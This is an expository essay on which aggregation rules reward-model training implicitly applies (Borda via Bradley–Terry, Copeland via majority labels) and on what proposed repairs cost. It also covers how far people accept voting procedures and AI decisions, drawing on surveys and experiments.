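A developer who trains a reward model adopts an aggregation rule, usually without naming it. The rule depends partly on the training loss, the number that training minimizes, and partly on how the developer collects and prepares the labels. The five evaluators get reply B with the standard loss and unaltered labels, but reply A if the developer cleans up the labels in one common way.

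### The rule inside the Bradley–Terry loss

Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer reply y to reply z, and let σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), which turns a lead in score into a predicted probability. For one prompt, the Bradley–Terry loss is

L(r) = − Σ P(y ≻ z) × log σ(r_y − r_z),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different replies. Each preference for y over z adds a penalty, which is small if y already scores well above z and large if y scores below it.

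Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that minimising this loss ranks replies in the same order as the Borda rule. The proof assumes that the developer knows P for every pair, that all pairs count equally, and that the model can give each reply any score.

1. Raise the score of one reply, y, very slightly. The loss changes at a rate equal to the sum of σ(r_y − r_z) − P(y ≻ z) over all the other replies z.
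2. At the minimum, this rate must be zero. Each reply's predicted wins, added up over its opponents, therefore equal its actual wins.
3. Count half a win for comparing a reply with itself. A reply with score t then has f(t) = Σ σ(t − r_z) predicted wins, where the sum now covers all replies, and f always rises with t.
4. The same f applies to every reply, so a reply with more actual wins must have a higher score.

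Counting wins in this way is the same as counting Borda points. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity in the second step to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

For the five evaluators, the best-fitting scores are as follows. Only the gaps between scores matter, so A's score is set to 0.

| Reply | Share preferring it to each of the others | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 (over B), 0.6 (over C) | 0.6 | 0 |
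| B | 0.4 (over A), 1.0 (over C) | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 (over A), 0 (over B) | 0.2 | −1.24 |

B leads, and the fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. One score per reply can't reproduce all three splits, so the fit matches the averages but mispredicts this comparison.

Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to favour replies with higher scores. In the textbook version, a penalty keeps the assistant close to the model it started from, and a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score), where a larger β gives the score more weight relative to the penalty. When β is large, a small lead in score can make the assistant almost certain to choose that reply. If the three replies start out equally likely, B ends up with 51% of the probability when β is 1 and 95% when β is 10.

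Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested this on the same pattern of preferences, with three colours in place of the replies. They trained a small language model on 2,048 simulated comparisons. Ordinary RLHF gave almost all the probability to the colour in B's position. RLHF switched to the majority's favourite when they dropped the colour in C's position from the data.

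Maura-Rivero and colleagues call B's victory counterintuitive, and much of this literature treats it as a defect. That judgement seems hasty, since most people who had to choose for five strangers also picked B. Halpern and colleagues mention a more serious complaint, that this kind of scoring can favour bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

### Majority labels and single labels

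Developers who collect several labels for each pair often keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects have done this, treating disagreement among evaluators as noise. For the five evaluators, the training data would then show A always beating B and C, and B always beating C. The average win rates for A, B and C become 1, 0.5 and 0, so A leads. In general, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to majority choices ranks replies by the Copeland rule.

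So a step that looks like data cleaning changes the winner. It also removes any limit on the scores, because widening the gap between A and B now always lowers the loss. The final gap depends on when the developer stops training and on any penalty for large scores.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point out that when each pair has only one label, which they say is usual, every recorded preference is 0 or 1 and the fit also picks the majority winner if there is one. They offer this as a reason why RLHF works well in practice despite violating so many conditions from social choice theory.

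But this guarantee applies only to the recorded labels, not to the population. Suppose each of the three pairs is labeled by one of the five evaluators, drawn independently at random. A then wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24%. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts, so single labels will tend to average out to the original 60–40 splits, and the result should look more like Borda again.

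### Where the idealised result breaks

The proof assumes that people compare all pairs equally often. If the five evaluators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either with C, A gets the highest fitted score, even if no labels are altered. This happens because B's lead comes entirely from its wins over C, which are now a smaller share of the comparisons.

Real data cover few of the possible pairs, since 100 replies make 4,950. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated 100 items and found that choosing each pair based on earlier results greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed. Their best method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while Bradley–Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. However, each simulated item had one true value, so all disagreement was noise.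 When people really disagree, a method that keeps matching close rivals would compare A with its close rival B more often than with C, which could change the winner.

**Near-duplicates.** The winner also depends on how many versions of each reply the developer samples, even if nobody's opinion of the replies changes. Suppose the sample gains three paraphrases of A that people like exactly as much as A. A's average win rate falls to 0.54 and B's to 0.52, so A now leads. Extra copies of C would instead widen B's lead.

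**Restricted reward models.** A real reward model computes each reply's score from features of the text, so it can't change one score without changing others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studied reward models that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. It found that the best-fitting model can rank one reply above another even when every annotator ranked them the other way.

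*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this happens with an example that needs only one annotator. In a version with numbers, each reply has two features, and the annotator's own score is the second feature plus half the first.

| Reply | Features | Annotator's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
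| Z | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator ranks Z above Y, but the fitted model ranks Y above Z. The developer has capped the overall size of the weights, so the model can't make every gap between replies large. X differs from Y and Z about ten times as much as they differ from each other, and widening the gaps between X and the other two lowers the loss most. The best weights are therefore close to 1 and 0.06, with almost no weight on the feature that makes Z better than Y. With several annotators, the same reversal can happen without an explicit cap, because their disagreements penalise large weights in much the same way.

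More flexible models don't remove the problem completely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They prove only that bad cases exist and don't measure how often a large commercial reward model gets a unanimous comparison wrong.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) argues that greater flexibility also has a drawback. Suppose people prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. A crude model that represents A and B identically gives them the same score and misses the real preference between them. A finer model distinguishes all three replies, but no set of scores can fit preferences that form a cycle. In tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an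 intermediate level of detail.

**Hidden differences between annotators.** Even perfect pairwise comparison data can hide how strongly people prefer one option. Suppose 60% of people get 3 more points of benefit from A than from B, the other 40% get 10 more from B than from A, and everyone chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A wins 57% of comparisons, although the total gain from choosing B is more than twice the total gain from choosing A. The minority already choose B almost every time, so the extra strength of their preference has almost no effect on the labels.

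Asking each person for more than one comparison would help. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that two comparisons per person can, under certain conditions, distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, which one comparison per person can't do. Response times also give some indication of how strongly people feel.

### Repairs and what they cost

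Most proposed repairs start from a condition in social choice theory and change the loss or the training method to meet it.

To handle near-duplicates, Procaccia and others proposed weighting each reply by the share of the space of possible replies that is closer to it than to any other sampled reply. Ten paraphrases then have roughly the same combined weight as a single reply would have had. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the chosen measure of similarity. Someone must still decide, for example, whether "take two tablets" and "take up to two tablets" are the same answer.

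An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, designed losses that follow other voting rules. Their version of the Kemeny rule replaces the Bradley–Terry penalty with σ(−lead / τ), where the lead is the preferred reply's score minus the other reply's score. As τ shrinks, the penalty approaches 1 for each label that the ranking contradicts and 0 for each label it matches. For the five evaluators, this loss would put A first, as the Kemeny rule did earlier.

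A flat penalty makes training harder, because a small change in score barely affects the loss once a pair is clearly in the wrong order. An and colleagues tested their losses only on simulated preferences among five to nine options, with a separate score for each option, and did not train a language model. They also present a loss for the Copeland rule, but without smoothing it counts contradicted labels just as the Kemeny loss does, so it may not follow Copeland when the two rules disagree.

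Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, score each reply with a weighted sum of its features plus a separate correction. They look for the smallest corrections that make the scores respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible without a cycle. This always works for replies in the data, but a new reply has no correction, so a developer can score it only with the weighted sum. The weighted sum alone still broke the conditions in some cases, though 16% less often than Bradley–Terry on one real dataset.

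Hollender and Kraiczy instead change the data, and show that simple reward models do respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons are spread evenly in all directions in the space of features and the two replies in each pair are always equally far apart. The models can still violate majority preferences under these conditions, and real replies are unlikely to be spread this evenly. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn more generally that conditions built into training as soft penalties can be violated without any visible sign.

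**Dropping the single score.** Nash learning from human feedback trains the assistant to write replies that people prefer, on average, to those of any rival version of itself. In the simplest case, the result is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the replies that no other set can beat in majority votes. If there is a majority winner, that reply gets all the probability. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment, this method chose the majority's favourite colour whether or not the third colour was present. When preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the probability, while ordinary RLHF settled on one arbitrarily.

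Nash learning also has the best possible guarantee about total benefit when each person makes only one comparison and chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, when people choose very consistently, Nash learning's worst-case loss is at most about half that of ordinary RLHF. However, near-copies can change the method's result, no matter how small their differences, although exact copies can't.

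Nash learning also does little for minorities. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two groups of almost equal size that want different replies. Without a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, both ordinary RLHF and Nash learning always give the slightly larger group's reply, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes flips the result. Giving each reply a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first would avoid this.

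Pairwise data don't always reveal those shares. If half the people rank the replies A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison is tied. Every comparison is also tied if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. But A is the favourite of half the people in the first population and of nobody in the second. The data do limit the possible shares, since anyone who ranks A first must prefer it to every other reply. For the five evaluators, only one possibility remains, 60% for A and 40% for B. Kim and colleagues work out which shares are possible and choose probabilities close to them, with a setting that moves the result towards the majority winner. Their standard of proportionality depends only on first choices, so it doesn't require giving any probability to a reply that everybody ranks second.

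| Repair | What it secures | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdicts as labels | The majority winner, when there is one | All information about how close the vote was |
| Weighting by similarity | Near-copies barely change the scores | Needs an agreed measure of similarity |
| Kemeny-style loss | The ranking that contradicts fewest labels | Easy training, and so far any test on a language model |
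| A correction for each reply | Unanimous and most majority preferences | Any guarantee for new replies |
| Nash learning | The majority winner, and a mixture when there is a cycle | A share for the minority when there is a majority winner |
| Proportional probabilities | Some probability for each group's favourite | The certainty that the majority winner is chosen |

A developer cannot use any of these repairs to determine whether A or B is the right answer for the five evaluators. A developer who wants B has no reason to replace the ordinary loss except to handle near-copies and limited reward models.

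### Rules that companies chose openly

Anthropic used an explicit rule in Collective Constitutional AI, a project that Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described in 2024. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals through Polis, an online platform. Polis sorted the voters into groups with similar voting records, which in this case produced two groups. The researchers then selected principles by "group-aware consensus". For two groups, the score of a proposal is

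(a₁ + 1) / (n₁ + 2) × (a₂ + 1) / (n₂ + 2),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group who voted on it, and a₁ and a₂ are the numbers who agreed. Each fraction estimates the share of a group that agrees, and the added 1 and 2 keep it near one half when few people have voted. The rule is therefore a Nash product with groups in place of individuals.

Suppose the groups have 700 and 300 members and everyone votes. One proposal has the support of 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller, or 69% of all voters. Another has the support of 60% of each group. The first scores about 0.18 and the second about 0.36, so the second wins despite having fewer supporters. The scoring protects the smaller group here, but it doesn't protect people who are too few or too scattered for the software to identify them as a cluster.

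The rule also covered only part of the process, because the researchers merged and reworded similar proposals and then trained a model on the result. In Anthropic's original method of constitutional training, a model compares two replies using a randomly drawn principle, and the developer fits a reward model to many such comparisons. This works much like a Borda count in which the principles are the voters. Hollender and Kraiczy analyse the method this way and warn that a reply could earn a higher reward than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic.

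OpenAI's collective alignment work left more of the decision to its staff. In 2025 the company asked over 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible replies to questions about contested values, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that says how its models should behave. It turned some of the differences into proposed changes, then adopted some of those proposals and set others aside. Staff used the rankings as evidence when deciding which changes to adopt, rather than applying a formula to them.

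### Averaging models of people's morals

Another approach is to learn a separate model of each person's moral preferences and average the models. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this for the Moral Machine data on self-driving cars. Each model is a list of weights on factors such as the number of lives saved or the ages of the people involved, and the group's model uses the average weights.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how this rule affects a minority. It assumes two groups, each with members who agree among themselves, and considers only cases where the groups disagree. Even if everyone answers honestly, the share of these cases in which the minority gets its way is smaller than its share of the population.

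A simple model with two features shows why. In the model, each group's weights form an arrow of the same length, and cases are spread evenly in all directions. The average arrow is closer to the majority's, and the closer it is, the fewer disputes the minority wins.

| Angle between the groups' arrows | Disputes won by a minority of 30% |
|---|---|
| 90° | 26% |
| 120° | 21% |
| 150° | 13% |
| 180° | 0% |

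The minority loses most when its preferences differ most from the majority's. If the two groups want exactly opposite things, the average arrow points the same way as the majority's, just as it would if the minority had given no feedback.

Exaggeration makes the problems with averaging worse. Feffer and colleagues found that if people misreport their weights to pull the average towards their own view, there may be no stable outcome, and in any stable outcome of the kind they studied, the majority wins every dispute. As an alternative, they discuss picking a person at random and using that person's model. This would give a 30% minority about 30% of the disputed decisions, but identical cases could get different answers.

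### Language models that weigh opinions themselves

Language models increasingly combine opinions while answering, without a separate step for doing so. An assistant may read several reviews and recommend a restaurant, or read three experts' reports and state a risk. Nobody has to specify a rule for combining the opinions, so the only way to find out which rule the model's answers resemble is to test the model.

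Moore and colleagues did this in 2024 with GPT-4 and other models of the time, using the same kind of health scenarios they had given to people. They reported important mismatches between the models' choices and the human participants' choices. Du's test showed that newer models don't share a single rule.

Combining several models' answers doesn't necessarily bring the result closer to people's answers. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave 1,000 Moral Machine dilemmas to five language models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3. The models voted separately and then, if they disagreed, debated for up to five rounds. They were unanimous in 36% of cases before any debate and in 95% by the end.

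To compare the models with people, Todorov and colleagues measured how much each feature of a case, such as whether the potential victims are humans or animals, changes their chance of being spared. They then averaged the gaps between the models' figures and those of human respondents.

| | Gap before debate | Gap after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | 0.030 | 0.368 |
| Number of lives | 0.064 | 0.258 |
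| Age | 0.341 | 0.280 |
| Gender | 0.112 | 0.005 |
| Average of all nine features | 0.209 | 0.315 |

The models' choices were at first close to people's on several features, but debate pushed the models towards simple principles such as always saving humans. Human respondents also mostly save humans, but not always.

Some of this shift might have happened without any debate. The first column pools all five votes on each dilemma, while the second uses one collective decision. Turning five votes into one decision makes moderate preferences look more extreme, much as majority labels do in reward modelling. For example, five models that each independently save the humans 70% of the time would save them 84% of the time by majority vote, by the same arithmetic as in Condorcet's jury theorem. Comparing the collective decisions with a plain majority vote would show how much of the shift came from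 the arguments.

The models in this experiment were also weighing each other's opinions, which differs from weighing the opinions of users or experts. A developer who wants a particular rule would do better to name it, since the models Du tested applied a named rule without error. For anything more complicated than a few ratings, ordinary code can do the calculation and the language model can explain the result.

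## Whether people accept the result and the rule

People may reject an answer or the aggregation rule that produced it, even if the developer chose the rule carefully and explains every answer. Suppose an assistant gives the five evaluators reply B because B wins under the Borda rule. One of the three who prefer A might dislike that result but consider the rule fair, which is procedure acceptance without outcome acceptance. Either opinion can change. For example, the same evaluator might stop supporting the rule after learning that B won only because somebody had also submitted C.

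Ambuehl and Bernheim see a difficulty for research on voting procedures because people who choose between rules have to imagine what each rule would do with different sets of preferences. This is often hard, and people may reject an appealing rule once they learn what it implies. A survey answer about an unfamiliar rule is therefore only a first reaction. People who have used a rule, seen its results or heard objections to it give better evidence of whether the rule will keep its support.

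### Choosing a rule with money at stake

In *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms*, Engelmann and Grüner (2017) studied whether people accept a procedure when they already know what they stand to gain. Groups of five voted on whether to carry out a project. Each participant first learned privately how much money they would gain or lose from the project, then proposed how many yes votes it should need, from one to five. The computer selected one member's proposal as the rule, and the group voted. A selfish participant would propose one vote if the project was profitable for them and five if it wasn't.

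When gains and losses were equally likely, 25% of proposals were unselfish, but only 4% of votes went against the voter's own interest. Participants who would lose €0.50 or less made unselfish proposals 39% of the time, compared with 15% for those who would lose €1 or more. Some of these proposals were probably mistakes, since there are four ways to depart from the selfish proposal and only one way to depart from the selfish vote. But people also seem to apply higher standards when choosing a rule than when voting under it.

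In another version, each participant had a 20% chance of gaining €14 and an 80% chance of losing €1. One person's gain outweighs four people's losses, so the rule with the highest total benefit requires only one yes vote. If everyone votes selfishly, majority voting approves the project in about 6% of groups, although it would produce a net benefit in 67%. Of the proposals by participants who would lose €1, 19% were for the one-vote rule and 56% for unanimity. So some people will support a rule that will probably cost them a little and help somebody else a lot, but most won't. Groups that chose their own rule earned slightly more than groups with fixed majority voting, but the difference was not statistically significant.

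Self-interest was stronger in a similar experiment. *Flip a coin or vote?* (Hoffmann and Renes, 2021) let 150 participants choose between several rules, including majority voting and a theoretically optimal rule. Under the optimal rule, the three members of a group each report what a project is worth to them, and it goes ahead if the total is positive, as under the utilitarian sum. Members also pay or receive money depending on how their reports are expected to affect the others, so honest reporting should be everyone's best strategy.

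Before they knew whether they would gain or lose, participants split about evenly between the optimal rule and majority voting. Their lack of enthusiasm for the optimal rule was reasonable, because many people did not report honestly. Majority voting produced more total benefit when the possible gains and losses were symmetrical, while the optimal rule did better when one possible gain or loss was much larger than the rest. Participants' choices followed the rules' actual payoffs more closely than the payoffs predicted in theory. Once they knew their own stakes, those who would lose mostly chose an option that ruled the project out, and those who would gain preferred tossing a coin to ruling it out.

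*One Man, One Bid* found clearer support for a rule that measures how strongly people feel. Under this bidding rule, group members buy votes, and the cost is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Each member then gets a rebate equal to the average of what the others paid. After trying both bidding and ordinary voting, participants decided together which to use from then on, and they favoured bidding. The rebates may explain much of this preference, because they compensate people who lose the vote. Annotators who are outvoted on an AI reply get no such compensation, so the result may not apply to them.

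Asking evaluators about a rule before they see any results should give developers a better measure of whether evaluators accept the rule itself, because people who already know which reply a rule will select may judge the rule by that reply. Hoffmann and Renes cite an experiment by Bol and colleagues in which people chose between two voting rules without knowing their own payoffs, and fairness strongly influenced their choices.

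### Sharing a city's budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Some now use the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from what remains of their shares.

Suppose 100 residents vote on how to spend 100,000 francs, and every project costs 20,000. Sixty residents support the same five projects, and the other 40 support two others. Under a simple vote count, all the money goes to the larger group's five projects. Under equal shares, each voter gets 1,000 francs, so the larger group can pay for three of its projects and the smaller group for both of its own. Equal shares is a proportional rule, meaning it gives each group influence in line with its size.

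Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, studied a real vote of this kind in the Swiss city of Aarau. With 1,703 voters, equal shares funded 17 projects, while a simple vote count would have funded seven. The researchers surveyed citizens before and after the vote and report that citizens preferred equal shares and considered it fairer. This is evidence that people who had used the rule for a real decision accepted it, but some of the approval may have been for the result, since with 17 winning projects more voters probably got something they wanted.

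A city can fund several projects, but an assistant usually gives one reply. The Aarau result therefore supports proportional rules most directly when an AI system makes many decisions or can offer several answers. It doesn't show that people would accept a system that gives the reply one group prefers on one occasion and the reply another group prefers on the next.

People's views on voting methods also depend on what the vote is about. In *How voting rules impact legitimacy*, Hausladen, Hänggli Fricker and colleagues (2024) had 120 participants vote on colours and on questions about COVID-19 using four methods, then rate each method's legitimacy. The methods were majority voting, range voting (scoring each option), a version of the Borda rule, and combined approval voting, which lets people vote against options as well as for them. On the political questions, only participants with well-defined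 preferences considered the more expressive methods more legitimate than majority voting. The expressive methods also did better when opinion was highly polarised. These ratings measure whether people accept a procedure after some experience with it, though only in an experiment.

### A vote among voting theorists

In 2010, 22 specialists at a workshop in Normandy voted on which rule their town should use to elect its mayor. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) reports how many of them approved of each of 18 rules.

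| Rule | Approvals from 22 specialists |
|---|---|
| Approval voting | 15 |
| Alternative vote (eliminates the weakest candidate and transfers those votes) | 10 |
| Copeland | 9 |
| Kemeny | 8 |
| Borda | 4 |
| Range voting | 2 |
| Plurality | 0 |

Under approval voting, people mark every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. The result depends on how many options each person approves as well as how they rank them. If the five evaluators each approve only their first choice, A wins by 3 to 2, but if they each approve their top two, B wins with five approvals to A's three.

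The specialists gave little support to Borda, one of the rules that best fitted how ordinary people choose for others. But the two groups answered different questions. The ordinary people already had the group's honest rankings and only needed to decide what was best for it. The specialists were choosing a rule for a town, so they also had to consider strategic voting and whether residents could follow the count. One of them, Baujard, stressed that voters should be able to understand how the ballots produce the result.

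The vote was also very informal. Participants wrote candidate rules on a paper board without much time to think, and some had a large electorate in mind while others had a city council. They used approval voting to choose the winner, though Laslier found that other ways of counting the same ballots gave similar rankings. The vote is good evidence that these experts disliked plurality, but weak evidence that approval voting is best. Because it measures experts' acceptance of procedures, it provides little evidence about what the public would accept.

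### Procedures for settling moral disagreements

In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked about much broader procedures. In their first survey, about 1,000 Americans rated how much they agreed that a good social policy is one that comes from a democratic government, from a debate between well-intentioned experts, or from thinking about the issue for a very long time. Other options included maximising happiness and choosing what most people consent to. On average, respondents agreed with all seven options, and they agreed more when the survey described a future society in which everyone was wise, well educated and looking for the best solution.

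Agreement fell when respondents imagined that this society would reach the opposite of their own view on abortion, but on average it stayed positive for every option except asking friends and family. This suggests that many people can accept a procedure while rejecting its result. However, most respondents expected the procedures to move society towards their own views, and those who expected this more strongly tended to agree more. Some of their agreement therefore probably reflected optimism about the outcome. People also tend to agree with survey statements in general, as Hobbhahn and Landgrebe acknowledge.

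Their second survey tested how stable these answers were. Rewording the questions made little difference. Agreement dropped when the decision makers had different political or moral views from the respondent, or when the survey reminded people that humans have flaws. Agreement was also much lower when the decision makers were benevolent AIs instead of benevolent humans, even though the survey described the AIs as smarter than the smartest people and committed to finding the best solution.

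Hobbhahn and Landgrebe interpret this as distrust of AI decision makers because, they argue, nothing else differed between the two scenarios. But in the human scenario everyone in society was wise, while in the AI scenario all the decision makers were AIs. Respondents may have objected to people losing their say, and might also have objected to a small group of benevolent humans making all the decisions. Which objection they had matters for AI training, because a system that combines people's judgments leaves them some influence, unlike one that decides alone.

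A third survey of 1,000 Americans asked how to choose the instructions for a powerful AI. Letting the company decide was unpopular for every kind of AI in the survey. Following the user's values was popular for a personal assistant but much less so for a government adviser. Telling the AI to consider many possible outcomes and do what it believed best for society did well in every case. Support for that option doesn't favour any particular rule, since people who maximise the utilitarian sum and people who maximise the Nash product could both say they were doing what is best for society.

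All three surveys measure first reactions to hypothetical procedures. Respondents did not have to live with a decision, and they saw no worked examples of how a procedure could go wrong.

### Trusting a formula over a person

Some recommended rules are more accurate than unaided human judgment, but people may still not use them. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), participants could rely on either a statistical model or a human forecaster for predictions such as how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) summarises this research as showing that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans after similar failures.

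Under other conditions, people prefer the algorithm. Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice on numerical estimates and forecasts when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference was weaker among experienced forecasters and when people had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own. The two sets of results are compatible, because seeing the model make mistakes is what reduced people's trust in the earlier experiments.

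Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a review by Jussupow and colleagues, which found that people prefer systems that only advise and like human involvement even without evidence that it improves results. Resistance to algorithms was strongest when the alternative was an expert or someone close to the person deciding. In later experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

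These experiments measure willingness to rely on a procedure, and most used a single statistical model rather than a rule for pooling several people's judgments. Still, they suggest a problem for extremizing. With a prior of 0.5, the linear pool combined the three assessors' judgments into a 0.77 probability that the draft was unsafe, and the multiplicative pool combined them into 0.98. If the draft turns out to be safe, 0.98 looks like a much worse mistake, and an operator could lose confidence in the multiplicative pool after one such case, even if it is more accurate over many drafts. Showing the operator both rules' records over many drafts might help. Letting the operator make small adjustments might also help, but it could reduce accuracy.

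### Rules that look for approval from every side

Some systems try to secure acceptance by making approval across opposing groups part of the rule itself.

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A plain majority would let whichever side had more raters decide. Instead, the basic version of the system fits this formula to the ratings:

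predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous the rater is, and f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the system learns from the ratings. The product f_u × f_n measures support that comes from the rater sharing the note's viewpoint. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's general helpfulness, and X shows the note only if i_n is high enough.

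Suppose 90 raters come from one side and 10 from the other. If 90% of the larger side and 10% of the smaller side find a note helpful, 82% of all raters support it. The formula attributes most of this support to viewpoint and treats the note roughly as if the sides were equal in size, which would give it 50%. A note that 80% of each side found helpful would do much better, even though its overall support is slightly lower.

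In a 2024 experiment with 1,810 Americans, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs found that people on both the left and the right trusted community notes more than simple labels marking a post as misleading. This shows that they accepted the result. The extra trust came mainly from the explanations in the notes, not from greater trust in the people who wrote them, so the experiment is little evidence that users approve of the formula or even know about it.

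Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes a statement on behalf of a group whose members disagree. Each member first writes an opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the majority winner whenever there is one. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system writes a revised version in the same way.

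In experiments that the developers published in *Science* in 2024, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Participants' opinions also moved closer together during the discussion. The 56% figure again measures acceptance of the outcome, because participants judged the statements and not the Schulze method. Following majorities was also safer here than in an ordinary vote, because the language model could write compromises into the options.

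*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a similar test, maximum equal approval, for answers to controversial questions. Researchers would ask people on each side of an issue whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, given that it may include others too. The best answer is the one that reaches the highest level of approval on all sides at once. This amounts to applying maximin to the sides' approval rates, so it can disagree with other rules, as in this invented example with two sides of equal size.

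| Answer | First side approves | Second side approves | Average | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 45% | 70% | 0.43 | 45% |
| 2 | 80% | 58% | 69% | 0.46 | 58% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 60% |

The average selects the first answer, the product (which Polis's group-aware consensus resembles) selects the second, and Stray's rule, maximum equal approval, selects the third. In this case, Stray's rule loses 20 points of approval on one side to gain two on the other, which many people would consider a poor trade.

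Stray has begun a project to build evaluations of political neutrality, but the 2025 proposal is an argument for a measure, not evidence that the public accepts it. The measure covers whether people accept the outcome, since they judge the answer. It doesn't measure whether the answer is true. If one side is wrong about a fact, the most evenly approved answer may be vague about it. Stray calls the rule a democratic default for when more specific knowledge is lacking, which seems the right use for it.

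### What people want from AI

Accuracy is also people's most common request. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI language model should behave, taken from a survey covering 75 countries. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers, and no other value appeared in more than a quarter. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, others expert opinion, and some wanted the model to include unpopular views. They disagreed outright on other subjects, such as how human the model should seem and how strict its safeguards should be.

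These answers show what people want from an AI's replies, which is relevant to whether they would accept the result, but respondents were not asked how to combine conflicting views. They wrote only a few sentences each, so somebody who didn't mention fairness may still care about it. Sorting the answers by the values they expressed was also partly subjective, and two human coders agreed only moderately. Still, many respondents distinguished what the model should do by default from what it should do on request. A system that follows this distinction could avoid some conflicts by letting users choose instead of combining their views.

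People may also judge the same decision differently depending on who they think made it. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 US adults a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway train will kill four miners unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Each participant judged one of four decision makers.

| Who participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
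|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71% | 73% |
| A repair robot | 71% | 79% |
| A repair robot, with a mention that company engineers programmed it | 62% | 68% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to do this | 63% | 65% |

Participants judged the human and the robot similarly. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval of sacrificing one person to save four, even when participants were still judging the robot. Chen and Xie suggest that people hold programmers to stricter standards because programmers have time to reflect. This matters for whether people accept an aggregation rule, because explaining the rule also reminds them that somebody chose it. A user might tolerate an AI's decision to favour the greater total benefit, but object after learning that a company had instructed it to do so.

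The experiment measured first reactions to a single decision, and most participants in every condition approved of diverting the train. Other dilemmas may give different results. Chen and Xie cite work by Kneer and Viehoff on dividing scarce resources, in which people were more likely to say that fairness should come before total welfare when an AI was deciding than when a human was. If that holds more widely, the utilitarian sum may be harder to defend when an AI uses it than when a human official does.

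The participants in such studies may also differ from the people AI systems affect. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. Dai also doubts that polls are precise to more than one significant figure, and describes polls in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A developer who tests a rule only on existing users could therefore overestimate how readily the public will accept it.

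### The comparison these studies leave out

None of these studies directly compares how well people accept an AI that uses a human heuristic and one that uses a recommended rule. The Habermas Machine experiments come fairly close, because they compared a system that uses a formal voting rule with human mediators. But the system and the mediators also differed in how well they wrote, so participants may have preferred a statement because it was clearer.

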